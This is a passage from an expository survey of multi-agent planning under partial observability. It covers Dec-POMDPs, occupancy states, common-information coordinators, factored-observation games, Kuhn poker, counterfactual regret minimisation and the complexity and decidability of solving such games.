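Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the occupancy state contains everything a planner needs to solve a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. The Dec-POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are occupancy states, whose actions are joint decision rules and whose transitions are deterministic. An optimal solution of this MDP is an optimal joint policy for the original problem. Its value function satisfies

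$$V_t(\xi) = \max_{\delta} \big[ R(\xi,\delta) + V_{t+1}(\xi') \big]$$

and is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of $\xi$, just as the value function of a POMDP is for beliefs. A planner can therefore use what it has computed for one occupancy state to bound the values of others, which makes many POMDP methods available for teams.

An occupancy state has many more entries than a belief, and their number grows with time. With two doors, two rescuers and two possible signals, there are 8 entries after one signal each, 32 after two, and about 2.1 million after ten. The number of decision rules grows even faster. For two agents with two actions and two observations, the planner chooses among 4 joint rules at the first step, 16 at the second and 256 at the third. Their product, 16,384, is the number of pairs of three-step policy trees. The conversion leaves the set of possible plans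 unchanged and saves computation only by sharing work between them.

Some of the growth is avoidable. Dibangoye and colleagues show that a planner can merge two histories of an agent if they imply the same probabilities for the state and the other agents' histories. A rescuer who hears left and then right is in the same position as one who hears right and then left, so only the number of left signals matters. With such histories merged, 242 entries are enough after ten signals each. The saving depends on the problem, and histories that differ in what they imply about the other agents have to stay separate. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), the planner instead chooses the agents' rules one after another within a step. The paper includes a proof that this still leads to an optimal joint policy.

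The occupancy state is a tool for planning only. During play, a rescuer chooses a door by applying the decision rule to the signal it has heard.

### Common information and the coordinator

The planner above learns nothing during play, but agents often share some information. They may see each other's actions, receive the same broadcast or exchange reports with a delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis use the information all agents have to shrink the planning problem. In their model, each agent has some private information and can read a shared memory that only grows.

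One approach uses an imaginary coordinator that sees only the shared memory. The coordinator can't choose actions directly, because good actions depend on the agents' private information. Instead, it gives each agent a prescription, a function from that agent's private information to an action. The rescuer's four policies, such as "follow the signal" and "always go left", are prescriptions.

No real coordinator is necessary. All agents know the shared information, so each can work out what the coordinator would prescribe and apply its own prescription. In the other direction, any policy that uses both shared and private information amounts to one prescription for each possible content of the shared memory. The two problems therefore have the same best expected reward. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world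 and everyone's private information, its actions are the joint prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents add to the shared memory. The coordinator's belief is the distribution

$$\Pi(s,p_1,\dots,p_n) = P(s,p_1,\dots,p_n \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the common information and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s private information. All agents can compute $\Pi$, so they agree on it even though their private beliefs differ. It can replace the full shared history as long as everyone uses it. If one agent reacted to details of the history that $\Pi$ leaves out, the others might have to remember those details too in order to predict that agent's actions.

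Nayyar and colleagues count how many comparisons the method saves in a small example, which we can read as the two rescuers plus a radio report that both hear. Each rescuer's policy must give an action for all four combinations of report and private signal, which makes 16 policies each and 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two possible reports separately, comparing 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total. If the report is also correct with probability 0.8, independently of the private signals, the best prescription is to enter the door it indicates and ignore the private signal. The rescuers then earn 6 for any negative $p$, which is more than they could earn without the report.

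The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions. An agent with $k$ possible pieces of private information and $|A_i|$ actions has $|A_i|^k$ prescriptions. The table gives Garrido-Merchán's counts for a single step of the coordinator's problem.

| Agents | Private observations per agent | Actions per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
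| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

The method works best when agents have little private information. If they share everything immediately, a prescription is just an action, $\Pi$ is an ordinary belief about the state, and the team faces a standard POMDP. If they share nothing, $\Pi$ is the occupancy state.

Sharing with a delay falls in between. Suppose two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, eventually learn everything about each other but never know the other's last two observations. Each agent then has four possible pieces of private information and 16 prescriptions at every step, however long play continues. Without sharing, an agent that has made ten observations has 1,024 possible histories and about $10^{308}$ prescriptions. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several earlier versions of the approach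 for particular sharing patterns, including one in which agents pool their information at regular intervals.

### Agents with opposed rewards

A coordinator can rely on a team to carry out its prescriptions. The rescuers who compete for a bounty would not carry them out, because any rescuer told to enter a fixed door would gain by following its own signal instead. When agents' rewards differ, the prescriptions therefore have to form an equilibrium.

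Opposed rewards also make the common belief less reliable, because it depends on the agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with Kuhn poker, in which two players each hold one of three cards and bet in public. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or a queen, and checks two thirds of the time with a king. After a check, someone who sees only the betting should assign probabilities of 0.375 to the jack, 0.375 to the queen and 0.25 to the king. But if the first player secretly starts to check with every king, the correct probabilities are one third each. Team members can agree on their policies and trust the resulting belief, but an opponent may gain by making it wrong.

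The public betting and the two distributions over the players' private cards form a public belief state. If the rules and both players' policies are common knowledge, a zero-sum game with public actions can be recast as one in which both players see the current state, which is the public belief state. Garrido-Merchán gives this result informally and notes that it is the basis of ReBeL, a program that combines search with learned values in games such as poker. A position in the original game has no fixed value that such a search could use, because the same cards and bets can be worth different amounts depending on what each player's policy implies about the hidden cards.

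Occupancy states also apply when agents have opposed rewards. In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) imagine a trusted third party who plans for all agents, which turns a finite-horizon POSG into a stochastic game whose states are occupancy states. For zero-sum games, Cunha and colleagues prove that the value function is still convex under a suitable description of the occupancy states.

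During play, however, the players generally can't compute the current occupancy state, as *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses. Computing it requires the opponent's decision rules, which a player may not know. The occupancy state reduces to the state itself if both players see everything, and to a belief about the state if all actions and observations are public or only one player has partial information.

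*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) covers rewards that are neither shared nor exactly opposed. It uses common information to build an equivalent game in which all players have the same information. Under certain conditions, this game can be solved backwards from the last step. Each step is a Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which every player chooses an action for each piece of private information it might have. The two-rescuer problem is such a game. Working backwards finds only some of the Nash equilibria, and *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) notes that a game may have several others.

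## How the model relates to game trees

Game theorists usually write problems like that of the two rescuers as extensive-form games, in which a tree shows every way play can unfold. Much of the work on poker uses such trees, while research on learning agents mostly uses POSGs. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert each model into the other and what information the usual kind of tree leaves out.

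### Trees and information sets

An extensive-form game begins at the root of a tree and ends at a leaf, which gives each player a payoff. At every non-leaf node, either a player chooses an action or chance picks an outcome with known probabilities. An information set is a group of nodes that the acting player cannot tell apart, so the player must use the same policy at all of them.

In a minimal example from Garrido-Merchán, one player guesses the result of a coin toss. If the player doesn't see the coin, the two nodes after the toss form a single information set, and every policy wins half the time. If the player sees the coin, each node is its own information set, and the player can always win.

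A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they knew or did. Formally, every node in an information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can do just as well by randomising separately at each information set as by picking a complete plan at random before play. This can fail without perfect recall. Suppose a player turns left or right twice, but has forgotten the first turn when making the second. The player can toss a coin before play to choose between the plans "left twice" and "right twice", which makes the turns unpredictable but ensures that they match. If the player tossed a separate coin for each turn, the turns would differ half the time.

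Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015) show in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* that some game trees cannot be played as written, even if nobody forgets anything. In their example, a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether they are first, and earns 1 for a correct guess. Under the tree's information sets, neither player can tell, so each is right half the time. But if an organiser asks one player at one o'clock and the other at two, a player with a clock knows whether they are first.

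A game is timeable if we can give every node a time such that each node comes at least one unit after its parent and all nodes in an information set have the same time. The coin game is not timeable, because player 1's information set would have to come before player 2's if the coin lands heads and after it if the coin lands tails. To test a larger game, a computer can merge each information set into a single point and check the resulting graph for cycles.

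The organiser can hide the order fairly well by starting at a random time. With 100 time slots, the players learn nothing from the clock with probability 97/99, because only the first and last slots reveal the order. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has approximate timings of this kind, but for some games the timings take too long for anyone ever to use.

### Converting one model into the other

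Kovařík and colleagues turn a POSG into a tree by "unrolling" it, assuming that play is certain to end. They first replace simultaneous choices with successive ones, with each agent acting before it can see the others' choices. A chance move then selects the next state and the observations. Each node represents one possible course of play up to that point, so a state reachable in several ways appears several times. Two nodes at which an agent acts belong to the same information set if the agent has the same history at both. The payoff at a leaf is the sum of the rewards along the path to it.

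In the two-rescuer problem, chance first selects one of eight combinations of door and signals. The first rescuer then acts at eight nodes, which form two information sets of four, one for each signal the rescuer may have heard. The second rescuer acts at 16 nodes in two information sets of eight, because this rescuer also doesn't know which door the first has chosen. The tree has 32 leaves.

Each history at which an agent acts corresponds to one information set, so the agents have the same policies, payoffs and equilibria in both models. But the game tree is usually much larger than the POSG. If the rescuers hear ten signals each before choosing a door, the tree has 2.1 million nodes at that depth, one for each entry in the occupancy state, while the POSG still has only two states for the victim's location.

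Unrolling always produces a timeable tree with perfect recall. Kovařík and colleagues also prove the converse, that every timeable tree with perfect recall comes from some POSG. The nodes of the tree serve as states. Players observe their information set on their turn and otherwise observe only that a step has passed. They must not learn anything new by counting steps, so all nodes in an information set have to lie at the same depth. Adding dummy moves to a timeable tree can ensure this and at most squares the number of nodes.

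Unlike POSGs, trees can thus express games that make players forget and games that prevent them from keeping track of time. Kovařík and colleagues think that this rarely matters, because no real-world game against people can have either property. People do forget things, but the rules can't make them. However, Jakobsen and colleagues mention that researchers can erase the memories of two poker programs and have them replay the same hands with their roles reversed, which reduces the influence of luck. A POSG can still represent such cases if the modeller treats forgetting as a limitation of the agent instead of a rule of the game.

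### What a classical tree leaves out

A classical game tree specifies a player's knowledge only at the nodes where that player acts. It doesn't show when the player learned something or what they know while others are acting. For example, the tree is the same whether a card player looks at a new card immediately or waits until their turn.

A game tree also doesn't show which information is public. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish public information from common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Information is public if everyone receives it and can plainly see that everyone else does too, as when someone turns a card face up or speaks to the whole group. For example, if you know that a friend would happily pick you up from the airport, and the friend knows that you would like that, you should probably still take a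 taxi unless the two of you have talked about it. Working out what is common knowledge can require long chains of reasoning about other people's reasoning, but public information is easy to track if the model specifies how everyone received it.

Once this information is missing, there may be no way to restore it. Kovařík and colleagues give two games that have the same classical tree but differ in what is public and in what players know between their turns. They also find that the best existing method of reconstruction gives strange results even in poker. Along one course of play in limit Texas hold'em, one would intuitively expect 12 stages of public information, but the method finds only five, which don't match the rounds of the game.

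### Separating public from private observations

To keep this information, Kovařík and colleagues propose the factored-observation stochastic game (FOSG). It is a POSG whose joint observations have a public part and a private part for each agent:

$$o = (o_{\text{pub}},\, o_{\text{priv},1},\, \dots,\, o_{\text{priv},n}).$$

Agent $i$ receives a public observation $o_{\text{pub}}$ and a private observation $o_{\text{priv},i}$. In the rescuers' problem, for instance, the victim's shout is a public signal, while a knock gives each rescuer a private one. The public state is the sequence of public observations so far. Unrolling a FOSG gives an "augmented" tree, which specifies the public state and every player's information at every node.

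The public state is part of every agent's history, so all agents know it and know that the others do too. They can ignore any situation that contradicts it, including when they reason about each other's reasoning. An information set never contains nodes with different public states. A program can therefore split a large game at a public state and work separately on the part that follows. This requires the public belief state, which combines the public state with the probabilities of the agents' private histories.

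The FOSG is more convenient than the POSG but no more expressive. A POSG is a FOSG in which the public part is always empty and all agents act at every step. We can also turn any FOSG into a POSG by combining each agent's public and private observations into one. The agents still have the same information, choices and rewards, so results about one model apply to the other. But a program that is given the POSG has to work out which observations are public before it can split the game. Recent research on search in games uses FOSGs for this reason. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) also uses them as its formal model.

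### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to show the different views of a game in full. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can bet or also check. If both players check, the higher card wins the pot. A player who faces a bet either folds and loses the pot or calls by adding a chip, and after a call the higher card wins.

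The world-state tree starts with the six possible deals, each followed by the same betting options. The first player's view combines deals that differ only in the second player's card. The public tree shows only the betting, because neither card is public. The table gives the number of decision points in each tree.

| Tree | All decision points | Decision points after an opening bet |
|---|---|---|
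| World-state tree | 24 | 6 |
| First player's view | 12 | 3 |
| Public tree | 4 | 1 |

A classical tree has information sets for only six of the 12 points in the first player's view, because the second player acts at the other six.

The single public point after an opening bet is a natural place to split the game. The second player then only has to choose between folding and calling. With a queen, folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The better choice depends on how often the first player bets with each card, but that bet comes before the split. If the first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, calling has an expected payoff of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 2 = -1$, the same as folding. The first player keeps to this ratio in equilibrium, but still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

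### Methods that carry over

Kovařík and colleagues translate three methods for solving game trees into the language of FOSGs: the sequence form, counterfactual regret minimisation and subgame solving.

The sequence form makes it possible to solve two-player zero-sum games by linear programming. It describes a policy by assigning each sequence of the player's own actions the product of the probabilities of choosing those actions. In Kuhn poker, the first player has two choices at each of six information sets and therefore $2^6 = 64$ deterministic policies. The sequence form needs only 13 numbers: one for the empty sequence and four for each card, corresponding to "check", "bet", "check, then fold" and "check, then call". For each card, the last two must add up to the number for "check". As von Stengel explains in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, using these products as variables makes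 the expected payoff linear in each player's variables. The linear program grows in proportion to the tree, whereas the number of deterministic policies can grow exponentially. Perfect recall is necessary because all nodes in an information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own actions.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) plays a game against itself many times and shifts each information set's policy towards actions that would have done better in the past. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, define the regret for not taking action $a$ at information set $I$, up to a constant factor, as

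$$R(I,a) = \sum_t q_t(I)\,\big[u_t(I,a) - u_t(I)\big].$$

Here $u_t(I)$ is the expected payoff of the policy in round $t$ once play has reached $I$, and $u_t(I,a)$ is the expected payoff if the player takes $a$ there instead. The weight $q_t(I)$ is the probability of reaching $I$ if the player tries to get there. In the next round, the player chooses actions at $I$ with probabilities proportional to the actions' positive regrets, or uniformly if no regret is positive.

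Suppose both Kuhn poker players start by choosing every action with probability 0.5. When the second player has a queen and faces an opening bet, the first player is equally likely to have a jack or a king. Calling is worth 0, folding −1 and the current policy −0.5. The weight is $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and in the next round the second player always calls with a queen. This makes bluffing with a jack less attractive for the first player. As bluffs become rarer, folding improves and its regret rises.

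The policies may keep cycling in this way, but in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR to find approximate equilibria for simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em with up to $10^{12}$ states, 100 times as many as earlier methods could handle. Kovařík and colleagues prove that CFR produces the same policies on a FOSG as on its classical tree if the players' information determines their rewards so far.

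Subgame solving starts from a rough policy for the whole game, called the "blueprint", and during play improves the part that follows the current public state. The simplest version assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, which the opponent can exploit. In Kuhn poker, if the blueprint has the first player bet equally often with a jack and a king, the second player should always call with a queen. An opponent who actually bets only with kings would then win 2 chips from each call instead of 1 from a fold.

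*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes "gadget games", which guard against this by letting the opponent choose again how it reached the subgame. The new policy is then no more exploitable than the blueprint, meaning that an ideal opponent can't gain more from it. However, a gadget game can have many equilibria, and some are much better than others in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues reduce exploitability by more than half in some benchmark games by choosing among these equilibria more carefully.

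Splitting a game by public information works well in two-player Texas hold'em because any public state allows at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, which a computer can keep in memory. It is much harder in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that the players' common knowledge can leave $10^{18}$ possibilities open, too many to list. Their program Obscuro instead ignores positions that it can rule out after a few levels of reasoning about what each player knows. This can discard positions that matter, but Obscuro still plays at a superhuman level.

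## What counts as a solution and how hard it is to find

The methods of the previous section compute equilibria, but a POSG can have other kinds of solution. A team wants the best joint plan, and a robot's designer may only want a guarantee that the robot will eventually reach its charger. These problems differ greatly in difficulty, and some have no general algorithm.

### Different questions about the same model

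If all agents share a reward function, a solution is a joint policy with the highest expected reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, a solution is the value of the game and a policy for each player that secures this value. In other games, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement that involves a mediator. The mediator draws a joint policy from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying. For example, a traffic light can act as the mediator when two drivers reach a crossing at once. Each would like to go first but wants above all to avoid a crash. A light that gives green to one of them at random treats both fairly, and a driver who sees red does best to wait because the other has green. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that correlated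 equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, so a mediator makes no difference there.

We can also replace rewards with goals and ask whether an agent has a policy that reaches a goal state with probability 1, whatever the other agents do.

### When an equilibrium exists

With a finite horizon, each agent has finitely many policy trees, so the POSG is a finite one-shot game. Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the stronger classical result that finite game trees with perfect recall have a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The policies in such an equilibrium remain in equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand alone as a game, even parts that play would never reach.

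A discounted game with an infinite horizon also has an equilibrium. The reason is that late rewards hardly matter. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, Latha and colleagues bound the effect of everything after the first $N$ steps by

$$\epsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^N r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agents play an equilibrium of the first $N$ steps and then continue in any way, no agent can gain more than $2\epsilon_N$ by deviating. We can make this bound as small as we want by increasing $N$. An exact equilibrium also exists. From the equilibria for increasing horizons, we can select a sequence whose action probabilities converge at every history, and no agent can gain by deviating from the limit.

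This argument relies on the finite sets of actions and observations in the definition of a POSG. *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017) calls it "all but impossible" to prove that even approximate equilibria exist for a more general class of games. The paper instead studies the limit of infinitely many agents, in which each agent responds to the population as a whole. An equilibrium in this limit is an approximate equilibrium for a large enough finite population.

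An equilibrium policy may also have to depend on an ever longer history. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* gives conditions under which agents can limit their memory to a fixed length. The game with limited memory has a stationary equilibrium, which is then an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, nobody knows whether approximate equilibria always exist in games without discounting where several players move simultaneously and each wants to reach certain states. The question is open even if every player sees the state.

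### Team optima and poor equilibria

A team's best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared reward above its maximum by changing its own policy. But a team can also have equilibria that are far from the best. In the following game, both agents receive the reward in the cell, and $x$ is greater than 1.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | $x$ | 0 |
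| **Second action** | 0 | 1 |

If both choose the second action, they earn 1, and an agent that switched alone would reduce this to 0. This is an equilibrium however large $x$ is, so an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount. In a third, even worse equilibrium, each agent chooses the first action with probability $1/(1+x)$, which makes both actions equally good for the other agent and gives an expected reward of $x/(1+x)$. With $x = 99$, the three equilibria give expected rewards of 99, 1 and 0.99.

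The two rescuers face the same danger, because following the signals is an equilibrium for any negative penalty $p$. With $p = -100$, this equilibrium is worth −26, although they could get 0 by agreeing on a door. A planning method that improves one agent's policy at a time can get stuck at such an equilibrium.

### Planning for one agent and for a team

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to answer a question grows with the length of the input, which here is a full description of the model. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether some policy earns at least a given amount. Finding the best policy is at least as hard. Six classes of problems matter here:

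- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time is at most some fixed power of the input length.
- NP: if the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- EXP: exponential time is enough.
- NEXP: if the answer is yes, there is a proof of it, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.
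- NEXP with an NP oracle: the same as NEXP, except that the computer may also use a subroutine, the oracle, that answers any NP question in a single step.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if we can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, but not that it differs from NP or PSPACE.

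Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in an MDP is P-complete and that planning in a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. A POMDP has an exponentially large tree of actions and observations, but a computer can explore it one branch at a time, so it needs little memory. The PSPACE result, like the results for teams below, assumes that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without this assumption, a few digits in the input could specify a horizon of a billion steps.

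The proof that POMDPs are this hard uses logical formulas of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$...". *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows how to turn each formula into a POMDP in which the agent can earn at least 0 if and only if the formula is true. If a formula with $p$ variables is false, every policy earns at most $-(1/2)^{p/2}$. A sufficiently precise approximation would therefore determine whether the formula is true, but the precision needed grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 variables, the gap between 0 and this bound is about 0.001.

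Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for a team of two or more agents is NEXP-complete. This holds for Dec-POMDPs and even for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' observations together determine the state. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy achieves at least a given expected reward. It is in NEXP because such a policy proves that the answer is yes, and writing it down and computing its expected reward both take exponential time.

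The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard starts from a tiling puzzle. The input gives the side length of a square board, a set of tile types, and lists of the types that may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. The question is whether we can fill the board with tiles while following these lists. The side length is in binary, so 20 digits are enough to specify a board with about $10^{12}$ squares.

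In the corresponding team game, the process picks two squares of the board at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbours and the rules don't allow their tiles to be next to each other. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can avoid every penalty only if all their answers come from a single valid tiling of the board. Finding the best joint policy therefore solves the tiling puzzle.

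A single agent that saw both squares could cheat by naming the same tile twice when the squares were identical and any permitted pair when they were neighbours, even if no valid tiling of the whole board existed. Two agents are enough to prevent this, and adding more doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class.

The game's description has to stay short, so the state can't record the two squares. In the original proof, the process secretly stores one bit of each position, and the agents later have to repeat their positions without knowing which bit it will check. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* uses a simpler method, in which the process selects in advance whether the squares will be identical or neighbours. Neighbouring positions are easy to generate because consecutive binary numbers have a regular pattern. For example, 01011 and 01100 both start with 01,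 then the first has a 0 where the second has a 1, and after that the first has only 1s and the second only 0s.

Since P differs from NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most researchers believe, even exponential time is not enough. Some methods, such as the occupancy state and the coordinator, convert a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán points out that no such method can always produce a POMDP of polynomial size in polynomial time unless PSPACE equals NEXP.

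Team planning is easier, though still NP-complete, if each agent sees its own part of the state and the agents affect each other only through the shared reward. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that it is also NP-complete if each agent can react only to its latest observation. Planning for a single agent with this second restriction is NP-complete too, so the extra difficulty of planning for a team comes from policies that use the whole history.

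### Competing players and teams

Planning is in one respect easier for two individual players with opposed rewards than for a team. The game tree is at most exponentially larger than the POSG, and the sequence form solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the tree, so optimal randomised policies can be found in exponential time. This method doesn't work for a team because the sequence form requires perfect recall, and a team treated as a single player forgets what one member has seen whenever another member acts.

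Goldsmith and Mundhenk study competition between two teams of equal size. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total reward, whatever policies the second team follows. The policies are deterministic, and the number of steps equals the length of the game's description. If each team has at least two members, the question is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle.

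The first team's policies alone no longer prove that the answer is yes, because a proof must also rule out every possible response by the second team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk write the first team's policies into the game and record the whole history in its state, which makes the game exponentially larger. The oracle then determines whether the second team can deny some member of the first a positive reward. To show that the question is this hard, they extend the tiling puzzle. The first team has to tile a board so that its last row can't serve as the first row of another valid tiling, while the second team tries to find a valid tiling that starts with that row.

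In this question, the second team may sacrifice its own rewards to harm the first. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) proposes a version that rules this out. The first team must be able to get positive rewards, and must get them against every response that gives every member of the second team a positive reward. Allen proves that this version is complete for the same class whatever the team sizes, even with one agent on each side.

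Allen leaves the one-against-one case of the original question open. A one-member team would see all the squares it has to tile, so it could fake a tiling. In the self-preserving version, the two opponents can check each other's answers, because both lose reward if their tiles don't fit together.

### Computing an equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and the problem of finding one belongs to the complexity class PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, we are given one end of a path through an enormous network and must find another end. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for one-shot games with two players. A POSG with a single step can represent any such game, so finding an equilibrium of a POSG is at least as hard.

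In one-shot games, correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time if the input lists all payoffs. In stochastic games, the advantage depends on what the policies may remember. For finite-horizon games with policies that use the history, *Value-Set Iteration* describes a simple procedure that works backwards from the last step and picks a correlated equilibrium at each step. But finding a stationary correlated equilibrium in an infinite-horizon game is PPAD-hard.

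Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, construct discounted three-player games with perfect information in which every stationary Nash equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so none can be written exactly as fractions. With four players, finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem not known to be in NP.

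### Infinite horizons

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, however much time it has. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) shows that planning in POMDPs with an infinite horizon is undecidable. The proof starts from probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and move randomly between states. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. An agent that acts without useful observations faces the same question, with its actions as the letters. POSGs include POMDPs, so planning in POSGs with an infinite horizon is undecidable too.

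*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) includes discounted rewards among the undecidable cases. But its results on approximation cover only undiscounted objectives, because discounted values can be approximated by ignoring the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, everything after 66 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. A computer can, at least in principle, solve the 66-step problem and so find the value to within 0.01.

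The exact question stays undecidable because the value may equal the threshold. If the value is higher or lower, a good enough approximation will show this. If they are equal, no approximation settles the question, and a program that keeps improving its approximation never stops. Latha and colleagues use the same method of ignoring rewards after a certain point to approximate the discounted value of a class of POSGs, including when the agent cares about risk as well as the average reward.

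No such bound is available when an agent wants to reach a goal and doesn't care how long it takes. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) cites the result that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP, even to within one third.

### Reaching a goal with certainty

*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Doyen and Chatterjee, 2012) illustrates questions about goals with a card game. Two black cards and one red card lie face down. Player 1 points to a card, and player 2, who knows where the red card is, turns over a black card from the other two. Player 1 may then switch to the remaining card and wins if the final choice is red. The first choice is correct with probability 1/3, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

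In this small card game, player 1 can win with a probability of at least 1/2, but whether player 1 can do so is undecidable for games in general. Researchers therefore study two simpler questions: whether player 1 can win with probability 1, and whether player 1 can win with any positive probability. In the card game, player 1 can win with positive probability but not with probability 1. If the players dealt new cards after every loss, player 1 could eventually win with probability 1, because the chance of losing $n$ times in a row is only $(1/3)^n$.

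Player 1 may need to remember more than which states are still possible, even though neither question depends on exact probabilities. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, by Chatterjee and Doyen, gives an example in which player 2 secretly selects one of two states. In the first, only action $a$ has a chance of reaching the goal, and in the second, only action $b$ does. Player 1 sees nothing, so both states remain possible. A deterministic policy that depends only on the set of possible states always chooses the same action, and player 2 can select the state in which that action is useless. But player 1 wins with probability 1 by alternating between $a$ and $b$.

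To solve such games, Chatterjee and Doyen also keep a list of the possible states from which player 1 has not yet had a chance of reaching the goal. When the list is empty, they refill it with all currently possible states. Player 1 can win with probability 1 if some policy empties the list again and again. Each state is impossible, possible and on the list, or possible and off it, so with $n$ states the policy needs at most $3^n$ memory values, or 59,049 for ten states. If only player 1 lacks information, deciding whether such a policy exists is EXP-complete.

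The next table shows how much memory player 1 may need to win with probability 1 under three kinds of policy: deterministic policies, randomised policies where the player sees which action was drawn, and randomised policies where the player does not.

| Who has partial information | Deterministic | Randomised, own actions visible | Randomised, own actions invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only player 1** | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
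| **Only player 2** | Non-elementary | None | None |
| **Both players** | Finite, at least non-elementary | Exponential | Finite, at least non-elementary |

"Non-elementary" memory grows as a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height increases with the size of the game. Surprisingly, a deterministic player may need this much memory when it sees everything and only the opponent lacks information. Such a player can win from more positions than a less informed one, but may have to keep the opponent uncertain to do so.

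In one of Chatterjee and Doyen's examples, player 1 advances only if the two players' actions differ. Player 2 can't tell certain histories apart and must act the same way after all of them, so player 1 can arrange to advance after half of them. To get through four such steps, player 1 needs 16 histories that look the same to player 2, one of which reaches the goal. Player 1 therefore has to count histories as well as remember the possible states.

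More complicated games require a player to keep several counts at once, and building up one of them repeatedly halves the others. If one count has to reach $k$, the next may have to start at $k \times 2^k$ to remain large enough after the halving. Starting from 1, this rule gives 2, 8, 2,048 and then $2^{2059}$, a number with 620 digits. In this case, a player that randomises creates the necessary uncertainty without counts or any other memory.

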